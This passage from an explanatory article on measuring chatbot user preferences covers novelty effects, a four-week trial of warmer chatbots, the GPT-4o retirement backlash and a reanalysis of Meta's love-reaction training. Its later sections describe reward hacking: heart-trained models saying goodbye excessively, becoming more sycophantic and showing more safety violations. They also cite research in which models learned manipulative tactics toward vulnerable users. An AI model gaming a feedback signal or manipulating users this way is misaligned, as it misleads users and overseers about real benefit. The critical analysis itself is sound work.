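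"Largely comparable" is too reassuring a description of Sol's result on emotional reliance. Sol scored 2.8 points lower, a difference OpenAI did not find significant. If OpenAI used the usual 95% threshold, the confidence interval includes zero, and if the interval is symmetrical around −2.8, it also includes −5.6. Sol would then fail a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. The real share of bad messages may have risen from about 1% to more than 6%, or it may not have risen at all, and only a larger test could show which.

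The online result could rule out a large increase in ordinary use only if the experiment was big enough. OpenAI doesn't report the number of conversations, a confidence interval or how it detected undesirable replies. Suppose these replies occur in 1 in 10,000 conversations. Detecting a threefold increase would take about 80,000 conversations per version, which OpenAI could easily collect. But if only a tenth of these replies occur in long, difficult conversations like the simulated ones, and they triple only there, the total rises by 20%. Detecting that would take 4 million conversations per version. An online experiment with a million per version would probably miss the increase, and OpenAI's online and simulated results would both be correct.

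Less worrying explanations are plausible too. The simulated users may behave in ways that real people almost never do. OpenAI also ran its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, while paying users could choose higher ones. The online result doesn't show which explanation is right.

To find out, OpenAI could compare the two models only in conversations where the user mentions self-harm. Reviewers would then have far fewer conversations to read. If one in ten such conversations contains an undesirable reply, they need to read about 3,600 for each model to detect a 20% relative rise, although OpenAI may have to search millions of conversations to find that many. It should select them by the user's first message, so that neither model affects which conversations qualify. It could report long conversations separately, along with the share that users abandoned early.

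## Measuring whether the preference lasts

A week-long test shows how much people like a new model in its first week. After a month they may be tired of its jokes, or they may have come to prefer the short answers that annoyed them at first. A novelty effect is an early gain that fades as users get used to a change. With a primacy effect, the gain starts low and grows as people who were used to the old version adapt.

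*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on MSN's home page. The new version replaced a button that opened Microsoft's email website, Outlook.com, with one that opened the mail app on the user's computer. Clicks on the whole page rose by 4.7%, clicks on the button by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%. Sadeghi and colleagues believe many of the extra clicks came from confused users. People who wanted the website kept clicking the mail button, and some may have tried the one next to it to see whether other buttons still worked. The gain in clicks on the mail button shrank quickly from day to day as users learned what it did, and Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying them.

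A gain can shrink over time without disappearing. When MSN made its link to Hotmail open in a new tab, users were probably surprised and tried the link several times, according to Kohavi and colleagues. The novelty wore off, but the long-term effect was positive and Microsoft kept the change.

### Why a daily plot is not enough

The obvious check, plotting the difference between the two groups for each day, can mislead because early results are very noisy and noise can look like a trend. In a 21-day test, the first day supplies about 1/21 of the data, so its standard error is about 4.6 times that of the final result. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for the full 21 days.

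Many teams plot the average of all the data so far, which makes the illusion stronger. If the first day is bad by chance, the average starts low and climbs towards zero as more data arrive. Kohavi and colleagues show such a plot rising steadily for four days in an A/A test, where both groups had the same version. They found that most suspected novelty and primacy effects were statistical artefacts of this kind. They also found no experiment in which either effect turned a significant loss into a significant gain, or the reverse. A developer whose users clearly dislike a new model after two weeks therefore needs good evidence before predicting that they will come to like it.

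A real novelty effect can also be hard to see. In the MSN test, the gain in total clicks was significant on the first day, faded over the next few days, and became significant again on the last day. Users had entered the test on different dates, so each day's average mixed people seeing the new button for the first time with people who already knew it.

Plotting the effect by each user's number of days in the test separates those people, but only frequent visitors reach a high number of days, and they may react differently from everyone else. Suppose a new chatbot permanently raises satisfaction by 8 points among occasional users and by 2 points among daily users. If 70% of people on their first day of use are occasional users, the average gain that day is 6.2 points. If only 10% of those who reach a tenth day are occasional users, the average gain that day is 2.6 points. The plotted gain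 falls by more than half even though the effect on each group stays the same.

### Comparing new users with experienced ones

A better method is to compare, on the same days, people who have just received the new model with people who have had it for a while. The company randomly assigns users to three groups and divides the test into two periods. The numbers here are invented satisfaction scores out of 100.

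| Group | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Old model: 59 | Old model: 60 |
| Treated from the start | New model: 65 | New model: 63 |
| Switched halfway | Old model: 59 | New model: 66 |

The effect of learning is the second-period average of the users treated from the start minus that of the users who switched halfway:

learning effect = 63 − 66 = −3

In the second period, the new model's gain is 6 points among people who have just received it but only 3 points among people who already know it, so half the gain has faded. A holiday or a rival's launch would affect both groups, so it would not look like learning.

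As in any A/B test, the averages must include everyone assigned to each group, not only those who stay active.

To follow the effect over more periods, the company needs to switch another group at the start of each one. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a variation that Google used for search ads. One set of users saw the new version every day. Each day, Google also showed it to a fresh set of users, drawn from a large pool of people who normally saw the old version. By comparing the two sets on any given day, Google could measure how far repeated exposure had changed people's behaviour.

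Google also used a simpler method, called a post-period, in which both groups get the same version after the test ends. Any difference that remains comes from what the users experienced earlier. Kohavi and colleagues describe a 47-day test whose effect on visits to Bing took about three weeks to disappear after the test ended. In another case, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and those users had not fully recovered after three months. A chatbot developer could use a post-period to find out whether people who spend months with a flattering model become less satisfied with a frank one.

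### Measuring learning in an ordinary A/B test

Few companies want to divide their users into many groups for every test. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore estimate learning from an ordinary test with a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the treatment group from the first period to the second and subtracts the change in the control group:

learning effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

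T and C are the average scores of the treatment and control groups, and the subscripts give the period. For the numbers in the table, this is (63 − 65) − (60 − 59) = −3, the same answer as before. In the MSN test, this method showed a significant novelty effect in total clicks (p = 0.0083), which had been unclear from the daily plot. The analyst can include people who join late by splitting each user's own time in the test into two halves.

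The method assumes that, apart from learning, the new model would have the same effect in both periods. Suppose the new model is especially good at maths and students sit exams in the second period. Its lead might grow from 6 points to 8 without anyone getting used to it, and the formula would give a learning effect of +2. Comparing experienced users with new ones avoids this mistake, because both groups use the new model during the exams. Sadeghi and colleagues say that seasonal effects large enough to matter are rare. The risk may be greater for chatbots, because a developer might change the system prompt during the experiment.

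Difference-in-differences is usually more precise, because it compares each group with itself and needs only two groups. With n users in total, its variance is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between a user's scores in the two periods. The other method's variance is 2kσ²/n with k equal groups. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 4σ²/n for difference-in-differences, compared with 6σ²/n for the other method with three groups and 28σ²/n with 14 groups.

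Even so, showing that a gain is fading takes a large test. When ρ is 0.5, the learning effect has the same variance as the gain measured in one period, so detecting the loss of half the gain takes four times as many users as detecting the gain itself.

A significant result also does not prove that users learned. In another Microsoft test, with about 300,000 users per group, an application showed a page about its new features the first time people opened it after an update. Views of the regular page were 5.07% lower in the first three days, but by the third week the difference was 1.23% and not significant. The special page appeared only once, so its effect would have shrunk as people kept opening the application, even if their habits had stayed the same. Sadeghi and colleagues nevertheless count the change as learning. A chatbot that greets users with a tour of its new abilities would produce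 a similar pattern.

### Holdout groups and early predictors

A developer can measure effects over months with a holdout group, a small random set of users who keep the old version after everyone else is updated. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that platforms such as Facebook use holdout groups to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes. Collis used Facebook's holdout group for a nine-year study of ads, partly because people can take a long time to adjust their behaviour. A chatbot developer who kept a holdout group through five updates could measure their total effect, including small losses that each update's own test missed.

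Holdout groups have to be fairly large. If nearly everyone else gets the new model, about 8σ²/δ² people must keep the old one, where σ² is the variance of the metric and δ is the change to be detected. To detect a change of half a percentage point in the share of users still active after three months, when that share is near 50%, the developer needs about 80,000 people in the holdout group. The developer also has to keep running the old model, which it should not do if that model has a serious safety fault.

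Long tests have their own problems. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn that cookies, the identifiers websites store in browsers, don't last, so a returning user can look like a new one. The people who remain after several months are also not typical of those who started. Chatbot users who sign in to an account are easier to follow, but people in a holdout group may read about the new model and open a second account to try it. Kohavi and colleagues also found that confidence intervals for the percentage effect on visits per user barely narrowed as tests ran longer, so a precise estimate for such a metric requires more users from the start.

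Waiting months for every decision would be too slow, so Google looked for early measures that predict long-term effects. Its long-term studies typically lasted about three months and measured whether people became more or less willing to click on search ads. Willingness changed quickly at first and then levelled off. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the direction of the change depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, as measured by the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. Google could measure both in a short test and used them to predict how users would respond later. Partly because of these studies, it halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, which benefited both users and the business.

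A chatbot developer could test early measures against its own past releases. It might find that the share of users whose code ran in the first week predicts three-month retention better than the win rate does. But each release provides only one data point, and with 15 releases, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.8. Google had the same shortage of data, and found changes to the look of a page much harder to predict than changes in ad quality. An early measure can also stop working once developers train on it, as Meta's reward model did.

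### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

The best evidence on how preferences for a chatbot's personality change comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 by adding different amounts of a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Two versions were relationship-seeking, with humour and displays of emotion and personal interest in the user. Two were relationship-avoiding, with a cold and formal manner, and one was the ordinary model.

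The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one version of the model, and to either personal topics or debates about government policy. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation on scales from 0 to 100. About 91% of those who started the trial finished it. Another 1,506 people had a single session with one version, and about 87% of them completed a survey a month later.

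In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By session 20, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing.

These slopes show how misleading a short test would have been. The gap shrank by 0.36 points per session, so in session s it was about

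gap = 11 − 0.36 × (s − 1)

On this straight line, the advantage averages about 10.3 points over the first five sessions, the same as its value in session 3. A one-week test, the length Meta typically used for its AI characters, would have shown an advantage about two and a half times as large as the one that remained after four weeks. If the decline continued at the same rate, the advantage would disappear after about 32 sessions. The trial ended too early to show whether it would instead level off before then, as willingness to click did in Google's studies.

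These ratings come from separate groups, and nobody in the main trial compared two versions, so an 11-point gap does not mean a 61% win rate. Each person got used to one model, and some may have changed how they used the rating scale. The trial cannot show which version people would have picked after a month if they had seen both.

Participants did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Over the month, they rated them only 0.2 points higher for helpfulness on average (interval −1.9 to 2.3), and the difference did not change significantly over time. In this trial, helpfulness ratings would have been a better guide to lasting opinion than ratings of how engaging the model was.

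Participants grew more attached to the model even as they enjoyed it less. Each week, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Sadness was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose in every group, but faster with those versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Over the same period, people felt less and less understood by the model. Those who had used a relationship-seeking version finished the month nearly 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

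The people who had only one session help to show whether a month of use mattered. A month after that session, having talked to a relationship-seeking version made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to the model at the end, and 44% of those in the month-long trial did. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had only one session. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one session or a month, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

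After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had not improved people's emotional or social health compared with the relationship-avoiding ones. The 95% interval for emotional health was within 0.05 standard deviations of zero, which rules out all but a very small average benefit or harm. Some individuals may still have done worse. About 23% of participants came to like their model less while becoming sadder to stop using it, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that relationship-seeking versions added one such person for every 23 users.

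Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers who train on short-term preferences will overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. The trial supports this for how engaging a model seems, but the researchers paid people to keep talking, while in ordinary use those who got bored could have left. The steering also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the effects may come from flattery instead of warmth. People also rated a moderately warm setting higher than the warmest one.

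### When users dislike a new model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Within hours, users complained that GPT-5 was cold and less creative, according to VentureBeat, and about a day later OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less sycophantic after withdrawing the April update to GPT-4o, so part of what users missed may have been sycophancy.

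An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare the two models without knowing which was which. Visitors voted on 5, 10 or 20 pairs of answers to the same prompts. Among those who posted their results on social media, a slight majority preferred GPT-5. This is weak evidence of which model people liked more, because the people who posted their results are not a random sample and VentureBeat gives no count of votes.

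The test also left out much of what people were complaining about. The developer told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise they were too easy to tell apart. This was sensible, but it removed GPT-4o's more expansive style. Votes on isolated answers also can't measure what it is like to talk to a model every day. The result suggests that some people who defended GPT-4o would not have picked its short, plain answers in a blind test, but they could still have been right to miss the original.

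Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analysed 668,063 Reddit posts and found a backlash around GPT-5 followed by a recovery around GPT-5.1. The recovery could be a primacy effect, in which users adapt to a change they first disliked, but the model had also changed. OpenAI says the complaints directly shaped GPT-5.1's personality, so users may have become happier because they got a warmer model. Telling these explanations apart would have required keeping a random group of users on the original GPT-5.

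OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested again. By then, only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. This suggests that most people had moved on, but it doesn't show that they preferred the newer models, because many people never change the default. The share was probably higher among people who could choose GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

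### Habit, attachment or a real loss

The complaints about GPT-5 fit at least three explanations. People may have been used to GPT-4o's style and needed time to adjust. They may have been attached to GPT-4o itself. Or GPT-5 may have been worse at some of the things they wanted.

Attachment to GPT-4o was clearly part of why people campaigned to keep it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of them, or 27%. The share among all ChatGPT users was probably much lower, because these posts came from people who had joined a campaign. In other posts, people complained that OpenAI had removed, without warning, a tool they used for work, or had taken away their choice of model. In 93 posts, people expressed both attachment and practical dependence.

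Some users described a loss of quality. In the Japanese and English comments collected for *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one user wrote that the new version "struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself". Such a complaint could be accurate even if GPT-5 was better on average. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) points out that, based on earlier research on AI companions, the campaign can be seen as grief rather than a rational judgement about capability. That interpretation may fit many of the posts about friendship, but it is a poor reason to dismiss someone whose work depended on the old model.

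A developer could separate the explanations by testing what each predicts:

| Explanation | People who never used the old model | Existing users after several weeks | Results on real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Don't share the dislike | Dislike fades | Dip, then recover |
| Attachment | Don't share the dislike | Dislike may last | Little change |
| Loss of quality | Also prefer the old model | Dislike lasts | Stay worse |

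New users are especially informative because they have no habits from the old model and no attachment to it. Suppose people who had never used either model prefer the old one in 50% of blind comparisons, while its regular users prefer it in 65%. The gap would suggest habit or attachment, although regular users may also have different needs. If new users also preferred the old model 65% of the time, the developer should look for a fault in the new one.

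The explanations can also overlap. A novelist might be attached to GPT-4o because it was good at helping with novels. Blind comparisons on the novelist's own prompts, with each model's normal length and style, would show whether the difference in quality was real.

### Why growing use need not mean growing benefit

People sometimes use a product more because it has got worse. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that made Bing show very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because people clicked on more ads. If Bing had kept the bug, users would probably have left eventually.

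To see why the number of searches misled, Kohavi and colleagues break it into three parts. The same can be done for a chatbot:

messages per month = users × visits per user × messages per visit

More visits per user is usually a good sign, because satisfied people come back. More messages per visit could mean that people are enjoying a long conversation or correcting mistakes, and fewer could mean that the first answer was enough or that they gave up. A developer should therefore look at messages per visit only alongside a measure of whether people got what they needed.

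Even visits per user can mislead when people become attached to a model. The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that people can enjoy a model less while becoming sadder to lose it. Users were also more likely to return daily to HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o. People may return because the product holds their files and saved instructions, or because their employer pays for it. Higher retention is good evidence that people want to keep using a model, but benefit should be measured separately, for example by checking whether the code worked or whether the user still thinks the advice was good a month later.

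### How long to run a test

How long a test should run depends on what has changed. Kohavi and colleagues treat one week as the minimum, because people's behaviour varies by day of the week. If a new model mainly writes more accurate code, two full weeks will often be enough, since users find out fairly quickly whether the code works and the developer can compare the second week with the first. If the change affects warmth, humour, response length or how often the model agrees, four weeks is a better minimum. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the advantage of the relationship-seeking versions was still shrinking at the end of four weeks.

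Before the test starts, the developer should set a rule for extending it. A reasonable rule is to continue until the 95% interval for the change in the gain between the last two periods lies within a preset margin, such as one percentage point. For a major release, the developer should also keep a holdout group on the old model for at least three months, if that model is safe to keep running.

| When | Outcomes to follow |
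|---|---|
| First week | Blind votes, ratings, factual errors, complaints |
| Fourth week | The same ratings, helpfulness, success on real tasks |
| Third month | Retention, whether past advice helped, reliance on the chatbot, distress at the idea of losing it |

In the fourth week, the developer can also ask people in both groups to vote on blind pairs of answers from the old and new models. Suppose people who have used the old model for a month prefer the new model's answers 58% of the time, while those who have used the new model prefer them only 52% of the time. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so experience with the new model has cut its lead over 50% from 8 points to 2. Detecting this difference takes about 1,100 people in each group, with one vote per person. This method measures the change as a win rate, which was not possible with the separate ratings in the trial by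 Kirk and colleagues.

To measure outcomes in the third month, the developer should survey everyone it assigned to a group, including people who have stopped using the chatbot, and report how many in each group replied.

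## A full check of one published result: Meta's love-reaction experiment

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to react with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a chatbot at Meta to earn more hearts and then running an A/B test. The most strongly trained version earned 28% more hearts per message. The paper gives enough detail for outsiders to apply most of the checks.

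The team wanted a signal from ordinary users because paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share users' priorities. They present hearts as a practical stand-in for satisfaction.

### Training a model to earn hearts

Users give a heart to only about one message in 1,000. To train a reward model, Han and colleagues collected a million examples from real conversations, chosen so that 10% had a heart. The reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that a response will get a heart, based on the response and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. On conversations from after the training period, it scored a response with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

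Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the type of conversation. Hearts are common in affectionate chats, so a reward model can do well by giving high scores to any response in such a chat. Nie and colleagues, who trained similar reward models for Meta's AI characters, found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied with the type of conversation, such as role-play or image requests, and that reward models could exploit this.

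An experiment in the appendix doesn't settle the matter. Using a public dataset of preferred and rejected responses, the team trained one reward model on pairs and another on single responses labelled good or bad. The second was only 3% less accurate. But the team had picked one response at random from each pair, so the prompt didn't help predict the label, whereas it helps a lot with real love reactions.

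They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and learned from the one that scored highest, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, each scored by its own reward model. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the moderate version and 0.3 for the aggressive version. This is a good design because the versions differ only in the weight on hearts, and a larger weight should produce a larger effect.

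### Counting the hearts

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. Hearts per message rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million messages would get 1,000 hearts with the baseline version, 1,097 with the moderate one and 1,280 with the aggressive one.

Hearts per message can also rise because people send fewer messages. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and both heart-trained versions tended to end conversations. If people using the moderate version each gave as many hearts as people using the baseline but sent 9% fewer messages, hearts per message would rise by almost 10%. For the aggressive version, 22% fewer messages would be enough to account for its increase.

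Han and colleagues don't report messages per user, so readers can't tell whether this happened. Dividing hearts by the number of users assigned to each version would avoid the problem. The paper also omits the number of users in each group, so readers can't check for missing users.

### Recalculating the intervals

The paper's intervals treat every prompt as independent. The moderate version's gain is 0.0097 percentage points, with an interval of 0.0007 to 0.0187 and a p-value of 0.034. The aggressive version's gain is 0.028 percentage points, with an interval of 0.0187 to 0.0374 and a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

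But Meta randomised users, so the intervals should allow for clustering by user. The moderate version's gain is 2.12 standard errors above zero, and significance requires 1.96. It therefore stops being significant once the design effect passes

(2.12 / 1.96)² ≈ 1.17

With ten prompts per user and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.02, or 1.18.

Both numbers are plausible. For a reaction this rare, a ρ of 0.02 means that if one of a user's messages has a heart, any other message from that user has about a 2% chance of one, compared with 0.1% for messages in general. That is believable because most people probably never use the button. As for the number of prompts, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that developers using a chat tool at Google averaged about 97 turns each over nine weeks, or about 11 a week. Meta AI's typical user may write less, but heavy users affect the calculation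 disproportionately.

Clustering can matter even when people contribute only a few observations each. Dubarry (2015), in *Confidence intervals for AB-test*, simulated 500 A/A tests using search-ad data in which the average user saw 4.3 ads. The "95%" intervals that treated every ad view as independent contained the true difference, zero, only 59% of the time. The actual standard deviation of clicks was about twice the estimate that assumed independence, which implies a design effect of about four.

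The next table recalculates both of Meta's gains with Fieller's method, assuming exactly a million prompts per version and a baseline rate of 0.1%.

| Design effect | Moderate version (9.7%) | Aggressive version (28%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.7% to +19.6% | +17.9% to +39.1% |
| 2 | −2.8% to +24.0% | +13.9% to +44.1% |
| 4 | −7.6% to +30.5% | +8.6% to +51.4% |
| 9 | −15.3% to +42.6% | −0.1% to +65.2% |

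The aggressive version's gain remains significant up to a design effect of about 9. With ten prompts per user, a design effect that large would require a ρ of 0.88, which is not credible. With 97 prompts per user, it would require a ρ of only 0.08, so the result is a little less secure if the test ran for months.

The moderate version's result has other weaknesses. Its p-value of 0.034 would not pass a Bonferroni correction, which would lower the threshold to 0.025 because the experiment compared two versions with one baseline. The 0.1% baseline is also rounded. If the true rate was 0.08%, the p-value would be about 0.06 even with independent prompts. On the other hand, "at least a million" may mean well over a million, which would make the intervals narrower.

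Even so, the moderate version probably did earn more hearts. Meta had trained it to do that, and the aggressive version, which put three times the weight on hearts, had a gain about three times as large. The main uncertainty is the size of the gain, which could plausibly be 2% or 20%.

Meta could calculate better intervals by applying the delta method to data it already has. Deng and colleagues note that most Microsoft tests that randomise users include some per-page metrics, so this is a routine problem. Nie and colleagues averaged engagement per user in their tests of Meta's AI characters and calculated the intervals with Fieller's method.

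### Why users gave more hearts

Length does not explain the gain. Responses were 1% longer with the moderate version and 2% shorter with the aggressive one, and P[Love] scores correlated with length at only 0.10. Han and colleagues checked the reward model for this bias before using it, and other developers should do the same.

The responses changed mainly in tone. A sentiment classifier rated the new ones more positive, and the team noticed more exclamation marks and cheerful language. When a user thanked the chatbot, the baseline wished them a wonderful day, while a response that scored higher on P[Love] wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity".

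Among the ten most common uses, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. In these conversations, a heart may mean that the chatbot comforted someone or that it told them what they wanted to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* includes no test of sycophancy or emotional reliance that could distinguish between these cases.

There is some reason to worry about manipulation of a small number of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned manipulative tactics even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to them. Meta's paper reports no manipulation, but a rise in average hearts couldn't reveal it. Someone would have to read conversations from the use cases where hearts rose most.

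### What got worse

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean very little, because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry reward model and their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would leave the model's predictions unchanged but reduce the 16% fall to about 2%.

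The moderate version scores 0.07 below the baseline and the aggressive version 0.25 below, or about 12 and 43 rating points. If these gaps were the same on every prompt, the reward model would predict that annotators prefer the moderate version to the baseline 48% of the time and the aggressive version 44% of the time. The moderate version's loss is small, but the aggressive version's is about as large as the gains developers announce as improvements. Annotators' votes would be better evidence of either loss, because Meta had trained all three versions against this same reward model.

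Part of the loss may come from helpfulness having a smaller share of the total reward weight, rather than from rewarding hearts in itself. The three weights add up to 1.0 for the baseline, 1.1 for the moderate version and 1.3 for the aggressive one, so the share for helpfulness fell from 70% to 64% and 54%. The team generally found that hearts and helpfulness rose together, and they attribute the loss to a limited optimisation budget. They could test whether the smaller share matters by training a version with that share for helpfulness and no reward for hearts.

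The introduction says that hearts rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but safety violations rose by 1.4 points with the moderate version and 1.3 points with the aggressive one. The paper doesn't give the number of safety prompts. With fewer than about 4,200 independent prompts per version, a 1.4-point rise would not be statistically significant. A non-significant rise would still not show that safety was maintained; that would require a non-inferiority test with a limit set in advance.

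Training on hearts would also be expected to increase violations. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. The team tried removing such examples from the training data, saw little improvement, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. *WildReward* (2026), a paper on training reward models from ordinary conversations, also found that users often respond negatively when a model correctly refuses.

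Han and colleagues also report no separate test of factual accuracy for the three versions, even though P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones. They concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

### Farewells and the moderate version

In the team's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and the aggressive version learned to say it far too often. In one published conversation, a user types gibberish several times and the chatbot says goodbye every time. The paper's summary of the A/B test lists visible reward hacking as "Yes" for the aggressive version. It lists "No" for the moderate version because the team did not see it repeat farewells like this.

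That "No" is too generous. The moderate version used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. Its increase in "bye" was 62% of the aggressive version's, while its gain in hearts was 35% of the aggressive version's. Both versions ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. In one example from an appendix that compares the moderate version with the baseline, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting with them. In a note on this example, the team calls such responses "reward-hacky".

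The word "bye" accounts for little of the gain. If the extra messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would raise hearts by about 1.3% with the moderate version and 2.1% with the aggressive one. Other ways of closing a conversation may account for more, but the paper does not report how often they occurred.

Asking fewer follow-up questions may be an improvement, since many people find "How can I help you further?" tiresome, but some questions are necessary. When a user told the chatbot that their day was going badly, the baseline response asked what was on their mind, while the response with the higher P[Love] score listed resources and asked nothing.

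Nie and colleagues found similar biases in thumbs-up data. Users often gave no reaction to a clarifying question and then gave the final answer a thumbs-up, so the reward models learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. Partly because of these biases, the team used predicted reactions only to help choose training examples, not as a direct reward.

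Han and colleagues suggest a less drastic remedy, which they had not yet tried. They would reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so a goodbye would earn a reward when the user was leaving but not in reply to a greeting.

### What the 0.95 correlation shows

P[Love] is also meant to predict, before a model's release, how users will react to it. To test this, the team had ten earlier models respond to the same 10,000 prompts and averaged each model's P[Love] scores. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of love reactions in those models' A/B tests.

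With ten models, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship is strong even at the low end. A developer could reasonably use such a score to decide which candidates to test on users. But a correlation doesn't show how large the prediction errors are, since it would still be perfect if every prediction were twice the actual change. The published plot leaves out the numbers, so readers can't check the errors.

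Meta had not directly trained any of the ten models to earn hearts, and a correlation of this kind can break down once such training begins. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal when a system behaves as usual, and says reward hacking occurs if a system trained on the proxy then does worse on the true goal than before. In one example, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes under normal human driving, but a system that maximised speed did worse on the true goal than typical human drivers.

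P[Love] remained a fairly good predictor of hearts under training. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. It ranked the versions correctly, and both overestimates could be due to chance.

The correlation is no evidence that hearts track what is good for users. If annotators' view of helpfulness were the true goal, both heart-trained versions would count as reward hacking by this definition, because both scored below the baseline. That standard is strict for the moderate version, since some users might accept slightly less help from a more cheerful chatbot. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model closer to its original behaviour when the proxy is only weakly correlated with the true goal. Meta would need some measure of the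 true goal before it could apply this method to hearts.

### Whether more hearts mean that users come back

The team chose hearts partly because people who give them are more likely to return. They compared users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were active 8 to 14 days later. Users whose share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in share was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

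But the aggressive version raised the share of messages with a heart by only 0.028 points. By the same formula, that multiplies the odds of returning by

1.08^(0.028/10) ≈ 1.0002

which is a rise of about 0.02%. If half of new users normally return, about five more in every 100,000 would do so. Detecting a change that small would take an A/B test with about 1.4 billion users per group.

Even this tiny gain depends on the assumption that hearts cause people to return. But someone who enjoys a chatbot on the first day is likely both to give hearts and to come back. The team adjusted for how much people used the chatbot that day, but not for how much they enjoyed it. A chatbot that gets more hearts by saying goodbye more warmly may be no more enjoyable to use.

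The calculation doesn't rule out that the new versions affected retention. A change in tone also affects people who never press the heart button, and it could make them more or less likely to return. Meta had randomly assigned users to versions, so it could have compared the share of each group that returned, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The paper doesn't say how long the test lasted either. A million prompts is not much for a chatbot on Meta's platforms, so the test may have been short. Duration matters because the main change was in tone, and a preference for a warmer chatbot can fade, as it did in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

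### What a preference claim should publish

Outsiders can redo much of the analysis because Han and colleagues published their formulas, their reward weights and examples of their model behaving badly. A reader could not fill in most of this list from xAI's announcement of Grok 4.1.

| What to publish | Meta's love-reaction test |
|---|---|
| What was counted, and the denominator | Hearts per message; about 0.1% for the baseline |
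| Versions compared | Three, identical except for a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 |
| Number of versions tried | Not given |
| Unit of randomisation | User |
| Sample size | At least a million prompts per version; number of users not given |
| Check for missing users | Not reported |
| Gain, with an interval that allows for clustering | 9.7% and 28%; intervals treat prompts as independent |
| Likely reasons for the preference | More positive tone and more farewells; length almost unchanged |
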